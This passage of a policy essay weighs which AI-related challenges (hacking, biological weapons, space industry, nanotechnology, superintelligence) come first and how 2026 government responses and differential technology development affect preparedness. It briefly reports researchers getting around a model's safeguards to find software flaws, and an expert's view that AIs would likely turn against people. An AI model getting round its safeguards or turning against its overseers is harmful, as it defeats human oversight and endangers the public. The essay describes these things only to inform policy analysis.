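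Google has already put AI chips in orbit, but only four. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reports that a SpaceX rocket launched them on a prototype satellite on 1 October to test how they cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. Google had concluded a year earlier that neither physics nor cost ruled out computing in space. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) lists the problems Google still had to solve, including getting rid of heat, sending large amounts of data to the ground and keeping the equipment reliable. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects orbit to be a more normal place for data centres in "a decade or so", according to Quartz (2026).

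These plans weaken one argument for putting space last. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to expand beyond Earth when they run short of matter and energy here. Earth still has plenty of unused sunlight in 2026, but orbit is already attractive because data centres on the ground have trouble getting permits and grid connections. Crowded orbits and disputes over who controls them could therefore become a challenge in the early 2030s, before large robot workforces and well before nanotechnology.

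A million satellites would still depend on industry on Earth, where people would make the chips, solar panels and rockets. If launches stopped, the network would shrink as satellites failed. A space industry that could sustain itself and grow would have to mine material in space, turn it into parts and repair its own machines. Sending people to do this work would be extremely expensive, so robots would have to do nearly all of it, in a vacuum. Such an industry would be close to what Cotra and Lee mean by self-sufficient AI, but in a harsher environment. Whichever of them is right about the date, it should come after capable robots on Earth. It could arrive much sooner mainly if somebody developed mature nanotechnology first and could send up a small replicating factory instead of a large one.

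## Whether early challenges leave society better or worse prepared

If large robot workforces and space industry come late, the people who deal with them will already have lived through AI-assisted hacking and probably several other challenges. They might come out of these with better laws and useful experience, or with weaker governments and less trust in one another.

Forethought thinks an early economic upheaval could leave society better or worse prepared for later challenges. Companies and governments might learn to use advanced technology safely, while society became richer, less corrupt and more willing to invest in safety. Or the upheaval might create a growing class of unemployed people, while small elites made the important decisions in private and new technologies set off wars. So even if we knew which challenge would come first, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the next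 one would be easier.

### How an early challenge could help

Early challenges help society prepare most directly through law. A government that already tests AI models for hacking ability can add tests for biology faster than one starting from nothing, because it has staff, contacts inside companies and some practice at keeping secrets.

People also learn from mistakes they can recover from. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer database will limit what its agents can do, and the same limits may be useful when agents run factories. Learning this way works much better for hacking than for epidemics.

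A change in public reasoning could help society handle the challenges that follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast events more accurately than the best human forecasters and to build a track record that anyone can check. Before responding to a wave of hacking, a government that trusted such an AI could ask it how each option would affect the government's ability to handle a pandemic.

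Finally, wealth should make people more cautious, because an extra dollar is worth less to you the more you have. Under the American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, its value is in effect proportional to income^(−1.4). If your income doubles, an extra dollar is worth 2^(−1.4), or about 38%, of what it was before. Staying alive is worth at least as much to you as it was, so you should be willing to pay at least 2.6 times as much for the same reduction in your chance of dying. That is a larger share of your income than before.

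Wealth from AI helps only if it arrives before the danger and reaches the people who make the decisions. Hacking became a serious problem in 2026, before AI had made most people noticeably richer. The benefit from wealth is more relevant to nanotechnology and space industry.

### How it could do harm

The institutions that early AI overwhelms are the same ones society will need for later challenges. FAI concludes that if people mishandle superintelligence, it will probably be because they had already mishandled weaker AI.

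Some of those institutions are already weak. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut the staff of the cybersecurity agency CISA by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If CISA has to spend a year on AI-assisted hacking, it will have few people available for anything else.

Attacks could also damage trust. If hackers send out convincing fake emergency alerts, people may ignore real ones during an epidemic.

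An early challenge can make it harder to agree on some responses to later ones. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicted that alarm over hacking would hurt efforts to pause AI development, because Americans would not want China's automated hackers to get ahead of theirs. A pause might be most useful later, when AI is close to superintelligence, but by then both countries might have spent years treating AI as a weapon.

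Emergencies also concentrate power and leave little time to think. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a very different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote this to show how faster technological progress could lead to riskier decisions. A government in a hurry is likely to write rules for the immediate problem, and those rules may not fit the next one.

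### Alexander's prediction and the American response

In April 2025 Alexander described how AI hacking could leave society better prepared for biological weapons. AI would become good at hacking first, which would put governments under intense pressure to step in and force them to face difficult security questions about AI. By the time AI could produce biological weapons, "some sort of regulatory framework may already be in place".

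The first steps happened within about a year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). The White House prepared an executive order and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that the government would get early access to models for up to 30 days instead of 90, according to the forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

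The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. Much of the rest covers computer security, including a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

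The order doesn't mention biology, but it could still help with biological risks. A general-purpose model that can design a pathogen will probably also be good at hacking, so the government may see it early and could test its knowledge of biology then. But a specialised biology model that couldn't hack, however dangerous, would never cross the order's hacking threshold.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict a new Anthropic model. Anthropic had released two versions on 9 June: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department sent a letter on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. The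 letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

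OpenAI was affected too. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said this should not become the normal way to release a model, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a wider release in July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the process is now voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen to a product the government dislikes. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, also describes how a president could abuse the system by secretly naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and denying the other party early access to the same model. It has no evidence that this has happened, but the example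 shows how a response to hacking could make it easier for someone to gain power unfairly.

Outsiders can't easily check, because the administration has kept the details of the voluntary process secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the details in August. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear by mid-October which models they covered. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so his two pieces are not independent judgements. The unpublished details might include biology.

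### Europe's broader rules

The European Union covered both dangers before the alarm over Mythos. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers of the most advanced models who follow the code must always assess four risks: biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, so that they can't relax their standards as a release date approaches.

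Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can now demand access to a model, order changes, have a model withdrawn and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission (2026) says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

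The European rules also have weaknesses. Companies choose how much risk is acceptable and have to publish very little about their assessments. The office that enforces the rules may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

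| Measure | Hacking | Biology | Planned or improvised |
|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order, 2 June 2026 | Determines which models count | Not mentioned | Planned, then postponed and cut back |
| American export controls, 12–30 June 2026 | Prompted the controls | Not involved, but officials could use the same power | Improvised |
| Anthropic's promises to the government, 30 June 2026 | Included | Probably included, since they cover advances "relevant to national security" | Partly new, announced as the controls ended |
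| EU code of practice and enforcement powers | Companies must assess it | Companies must assess it | Planned, with enforcement two years after the Act became law |

Alexander was right about how the American government would react to hacking. He predicted only "some sort of" framework, and the June order arguably qualifies. Nothing the White House has published about this process fulfills a stronger version of the prediction, that fear of hacking would also produce rules designed to catch dangerous biology models. Europe has such rules, but fear of AI hacking in 2026 can't have caused them. That fear could still lead the United States to add a biology threshold before AI can help a terrorist make a weapon, though nobody can say how much time is left to do so.

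### What a warning is worth

The announcement of Mythos was an unusually good warning because it came months before the British and American agencies reported widespread AI-assisted attacks. Governments were therefore reacting to the capability rather than the damage. For an engineered pandemic, only a warning that comes before the damage would be much use.

Mythos was also part of the solution. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that software makers such as Mozilla used a private version to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, and that a few weeks may have been enough. Preparing vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens takes much longer, as does getting the companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen every order.

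The time society has to prepare depends on how long a dangerous ability stays with a few companies before anyone can get it. Suppose a company discovers that its newest model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and a free model can do the same 12 months later, the short end of the lag Alexander expected. The company can put safeguards on its own model, but criminals can strip them from the free one. If the company gave the government access a month before release, software makers could do much of the work of defending against hackers in that month. To prepare for a biological attack, the government would need all the remaining time before the free model arrived, and probably several years before that.

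Sometimes there is no time to prepare, because other models already have the same ability. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. One was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and an American order to Anthropic could not affect it. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep attackers from gaining the ability to find these flaws. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison.

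A badly handled warning can also make the next one arrive later. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that an AI company that discovered dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the government, because officials had shut down a rival's product within days of its release without publishing the standard it had failed. If nothing forced the company to report the problem, it might spend two months improving its safeguards first, which would delay the government's orders for vaccines and equipment by two months. If the safeguards then failed or another company built a similar model, people could die because the government had overreacted to hacking.

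The companies' public behaviour has so far suggested the opposite. When Anthropic got its models back, it promised the government earlier access, faster reports of serious flaws in its safeguards and a share of its computing power for official tests. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before releasing it. But a company that wanted future approvals would make such promises whether or not it intended to volunteer bad news, so the first real test will come when a company discovers a problem that no one else knows about.

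A law could remove much of the temptation for companies to hide dangerous abilities by requiring them to report these abilities and setting out in advance what the government may do in response. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it lost access, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026. They recommended strengthening the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in the meantime and preparing tests for freely available models, so that officials would have options besides banning a dangerous one.

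### Decisions that can't wait for the challenge

Some decisions about late challenges have to come early, even if everything goes well in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse give space law and autonomous weapons as examples. In both cases the first rules are likely to influence what people build, and what they build will make the rules harder to change.

A country that has no autonomous drone army gives up little by agreeing never to let a machine choose whom to kill. Ten years later, the same country might have a million such drones, generals who have planned around them, and factories in many politicians' districts, so it would give up much more by agreeing. Drone armies could also help someone seize power, and the time to prevent that may be now, while most of these weapons don't yet exist and governments are still debating norms for them.

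Space is similar, and the American licence for a million SpaceX satellites shows that countries can set important precedents without a new treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily, or unless there is widespread approval. Countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing today, because nobody can build such a probe. If the agreement lasted, people could get superintelligent advice before deciding how to share other star systems, instead of leaving the decision to whoever launched first.

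Deals to share power, such as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest between the United States and China, are harder to postpone, because they depend on nobody knowing who will win. You can use the cost-benefit guidelines' figure of 1.4 to see how such a bargain would change as one side pulled ahead. Suppose the winner gets all the world's resources except 1%, which the loser keeps, and round the winner's share to 100%. If a country has probability *p* of winning, the smallest guaranteed share it should accept is:

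s = [p + (1 − p) × 0.01^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

| Country's chance of winning | Smallest guaranteed share it should accept |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% |

At even odds, each country should prefer almost any reasonable split to the gamble. Even a clear favourite should be generous, since an 80% chance of winning leaves a 20% chance of losing nearly everything. The room for a deal shrinks quickly as the favourite becomes almost certain of winning. Overconfidence could rule out a deal sooner. If both countries thought they had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 56%, and no split could satisfy both.

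This calculation assumes that governments are as cautious about what they end up with as a person might be about their income, but some leaders care more about beating a rival. It also assumes that the winner will keep its promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI may eventually make promises between countries easier to verify and enforce, but the tools to do this might arrive only when the winner is already obvious. Negotiators would then have to choose between an early deal that they can't fully enforce and a late one that the leading country has no reason to sign.

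### The same two events in opposite orders

Imagine two similar countries. In both, AI tools for checking claims and weighing decisions come into everyday use, and AI-run cyberattacks shut down many hospitals and banks for three weeks. One country gets the tools two years before the attacks, and the other two years after.

When a rumour spreads that the banks have lost everyone's savings, people in the first country can check it before rushing to withdraw their money, while people in the second can't. The order alone produces this difference, provided the tools are accurate and keep working during the attacks. But if half the population relied on one checker, attackers would have a strong reason to shut it down, or to break in and make it give false answers. People in the second country at least wouldn't be relying on a tool that could fail them in this way.

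There is also a good argument that the second country's emergency laws would outlast the emergency. The country would write them without the tools, and they would probably still be in force when the tools arrived. They might even delay the tools. In June 2026, all Fable 5 users lost access because of concern about hacking, including people who had never used it for anything related to computer security.

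The first country might write better laws, but that is only a guess. Its citizens might notice that a law against AI hacking should cover biology too. But the EU covered both in 2025, before the tools were in everyday use and before any crisis, so broad rules don't require good tools. Good tools may not be enough either, because people who agree about the facts can still disagree about who should pay.

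It is just as hard to predict whether people in the second country would want the tools afterwards. The attacks might make them eager for a source they could trust, or suspicious of anything run by AI. Researchers could get some idea by checking whether people whose hospitals or employers suffered AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 now ask AI for more or less advice than similar people elsewhere.

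The comparison may be unfair to the first country because it assumes that the attacks do equal damage in both. Forethought thinks AI that improved people's understanding would let them avoid major mistakes, so two years of better advice might have persuaded hospitals to replace their vulnerable machines. The attacks of autumn 2026 give some reason to doubt this, because ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency saw. Many victims had not followed that advice, although they could have found it without new tools.

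## Whether the order can be changed

The same events may do more or less damage depending on which comes first, so some orders may be better to aim for than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence should arrive before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could protect people from nanotechnology, so they would face only the danger from superintelligence itself. If nanotechnology came first, they would face both dangers, because nanotechnology couldn't protect them from a superintelligence.

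To take invented numbers, suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, civilisation has a 72% chance of surviving both (0.9 × 0.8). If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 80%, because superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology.

In a footnote, Bostrom considers a case for the opposite order. An easier challenge might serve as a "footstool", because dealing with nanotechnology could push countries to build better institutions and cooperate more before they faced superintelligence. For the two orders to be equally good, that experience would have to cut the risk from superintelligence nearly in half, from 20% to about 11% (0.9 × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.8).

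A milder first challenge could be worth facing even if people learned much less from it. If nanotechnology had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the experience would only have to reduce the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 19.2% to offset that danger. If nanotechnology were as dangerous as superintelligence, the experience would have to remove the later risk entirely. By this logic, AI-assisted hacking is close to an ideal first challenge, because it is very unlikely to end civilisation and gives governments some practice at controlling AI.

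### What the result depends on

Changing a single assumption can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Survival if nanotechnology comes first | Survival if superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 72% | 80% |
| Superintelligence removes only half the danger from nanotechnology | 72% | 76% |
| Superintelligence doubles the danger from nanotechnology | 72% | 64% |
| The risk from superintelligence halves by the time nanotechnology has arrived | 81% | 80% |
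| Nanotechnology raises the risk from superintelligence to 30% | 63% | 80% |

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive self-copying machines and good defences against them. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen disputes this in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), pointing out that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence might belong to somebody who would rather use the new weapons than prevent them, so whether superintelligence goes well also depends on who controls it.

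Bostrom thinks that a later superintelligence would probably be safer, since researchers would have longer to learn how to control it. If they halved the risk during the wait for nanotechnology, developing nanotechnology first would give a slightly better chance of survival, even if nobody learned anything from nanotechnology. But that is a reason to delay superintelligence, not to hurry nanotechnology. If people could delay both and then build superintelligence first, the chance of survival would be 90%.

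The scenario in the last row of the table is also a real possibility. Bostrom notes that nanotechnology could produce much faster computers, which might bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it.

The 10% risk from nanotechnology also depends on how long people have to live with it. Bostrom distinguishes a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from a *step risk*, which comes with a single transition. If nanotechnology carries a 2% risk each year until a superintelligence can contain it, the risk over five years is roughly 10%. If superintelligence followed after only one year, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would be 78%, and the order would hardly matter.

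Nanotechnology will probably come late because of the laboratory work it needs, so people may get Bostrom's preferred order without trying. Biological weapons are a harder case, because they could easily arrive before superintelligence. Someone who feared them enough could use Bostrom's argument to justify hurrying superintelligence. But vaccines and protective equipment also reduce the danger, without the 20% risk that superintelligence carries.

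### Differential technology development

*Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies, or slowing dangerous ones, to change which comes first. Bostrom introduced the idea in the 2002 paper. For biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines technologies arriving in a different order. There was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living away from Earth by the time nuclear war became possible.

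Sandberg describes three ways one technology can reduce the harm from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, as carbon capture does for a power station. It can protect people from the harm, as a vaccine does. It can also replace the dangerous technology.

It isn't always obvious which technologies are protective. Nielsen's examples include the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. A country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and its enemies might do something reckless before the shield was ready. AI that is good at planning raises the same problem, since it could help a government prepare for an attack but could also help someone plan a coup.

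AI itself could supply many of the protective tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), want people to speed up AI that forecasts events, checks facts, negotiates agreements and verifies that countries are keeping them. They would also speed up tools for particular dangers, such as systems that detect new pathogens. They suggest four ways to do it:

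- Collect the data that a tool will need, such as records of bad decisions for an AI that is supposed to catch them.
- Write tests that measure how well AI does the job, which give developers a target and let a model learn by trial and error.
- Persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on the tool.
- Build a product that people trust and know how to use, so they can adopt it as soon as the underlying AI is good enough.

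The second suggestion fits the evidence that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Someone who writes a good test for forecasting or negotiation may be helping AI get better at that skill sooner.

These methods need nobody's permission, whereas slowing a technology usually requires agreement from nearly everyone who could develop it. Forethought prefers speeding things up partly for this reason, and partly because nearly everyone welcomes useful tools, while people who want a technology will oppose attempts to delay it. It also thinks this approach could change the whole path of AI development. Forethought considers a silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous, so it suggests speeding up AI that changes society but contributes little to superintelligence. The world would then have better tools for coordination by the time superintelligence arrives.

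The tools could also help a small group coordinate better to seize power and keep it, and an AI that makes threats believable could encourage blackmail.

### Two attempts in 2026

Moonshot, the Chinese AI company, tried to hold back its model's hacking ability while improving its other skills. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

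Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, but the model kept about five sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. If scores had been rising steadily and the two models were six months apart, the removal set hacking ability back by about one month. Most of the model's hacking skill presumably came from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot also published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with the missing material and enough computing power can try to train the model on it.

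If every developer that publishes its weights did the same, attackers who rely on free models might stay about a month further behind, which would give software makers a little more time to fix flaws.

Anthropic's Glasswing project tried to put defence first by using AI to find flaws in important software and report them to its maintainers. Anthropic's ledger shows that the project has found flaws faster than maintainers have fixed them.

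The ledger may exaggerate the gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates its entry, and some of the reports may have been recent. But if the ledger is roughly right, a model that found flaws twice as fast would mostly add to the queue of unfixed flaws. An attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws before they are fixed. Software gets safer only when somebody writes, tests and installs a fix, so money for maintainers, or for AI that writes reliable fixes, would probably do more to put defence ahead.

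### A plan to delay superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal for changing the order is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo explained how the plan would work (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The two countries would ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each would check that the other was complying. AI companies would have to publish how they train their models, which would help safety researchers and let other companies and countries catch up. Governments would also agree to destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal collapsed. Otherwise, the race would restart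 with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power and go even faster than before.

Much would happen before superintelligence. In the mid-2030s, countries would pause AI development at systems that beat top human experts, and many companies would sell such systems. The economy would already be growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments would ration computing power so that it at most doubled each year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, and the rest would live on a dividend paid to every citizen. Robots would build new apartment buildings. Kokotajlo also expects today's political factions to have broken up and re-formed around new issues.

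The plan therefore puts economic upheaval, large robot workforces and big changes in public reasoning before superintelligence, whereas AI 2027 put superintelligence before nearly all of them. Kokotajlo thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, and complains that they are doing the opposite.

The pause could also undo Bostrom's preferred order. A huge population of AI experts might invent nanotechnology or new biological weapons before there was a superintelligence to defend against them. In 2014 Bostrom thought a ten-year delay would add very little danger, because an existential catastrophe was so unlikely in any one decade at that level of technology. That could change in a decade with expert AI everywhere. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% each year, the total over the decade would be about 9.6%, and the delay would have to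 cut a 20% risk from superintelligence to below 11.5% to lower the overall risk.

Kokotajlo expects the benefit to be much larger than that. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%. On those figures, the delay is clearly worth it. The plan estimates only a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

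The best order depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom's 2014 chapter counted future people equally, which makes a ten-year wait seem worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction even slightly. In a more recent working paper, Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays by considering what would be best for people who are already alive. They will die eventually if nothing changes, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many assumptions, the best strategy is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

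A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government that really believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies before it negotiated with Beijing. The plan leaves out the possibility of such a takeover. Its emphasis on a treaty may also make rivalry look more inevitable than it is, since both governments have reasons to fear AI's effects on their own politics and might slow down for those reasons alone. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress.

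A slowdown looks easier to enforce than to agree on. After reviewing past bans, Sandberg concludes that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can make the decision. Advanced AI meets the first condition, since about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could inspect, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. It doesn't meet the other two, because very many people want it and at least two governments would have to agree. A model that anyone can download meets none of these conditions, so a slowdown has to happen before companies release the models it is meant to stop.

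### How much room there is

There may be little room to change the order. AI companies compete hard, so if one delays a profitable product, another will probably sell it. Many useful and dangerous skills also come from the same underlying model, as Moonshot's experience suggests. Bostrom accepts the general point that if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible, and compares this to pouring sand into a box, which eventually fills up wherever you pour.

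Where research funding goes still determines which technologies arrive first. Bostrom also notes that scientists say it is futile to cut their funding because somebody else will do the research anyway, but hardly ever say that it is futile to increase it. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, since a ban is worth having even if it won't stop the most determined developers. Public opposition to nuclear power, for example, seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of reactor without an outright ban.

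Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that an important tool might be brought forward by weeks or months if companies already want to sell it, and by years if it is neglected. They don't expect gains of decades. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that investors may soon catch up, and that newer AI may make the work obsolete. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months could decide whether a defence arrives before the attack it is meant to stop.

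To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose forecasters expect a defence to arrive two months after the matching attack. If their uncertainty about the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 months, the defence has a 43% chance of coming first. Bringing it forward by six months raises that to 63%. If they had expected the defence three years after the attack, the same six months would raise its chances only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

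The order of challenges is easiest to change where it is hardest to forecast. Nobody is likely to make nanotechnology arrive before AI-assisted hacking, and nobody needs to. But a shift of a few months could easily change whether widespread screening of made-to-order DNA comes before or after AI that can guide a beginner through making a virus.

Forethought advises choosing work that the market neglects or that AI will be slow to take over, such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. A forecasting tool built in 2026 may be obsolete by 2028 because an ordinary chatbot can do the same job. But if a vaccine trial takes two years to produce results however much AI is used, one that starts in 2026 will still be ahead of one that starts in 2028.
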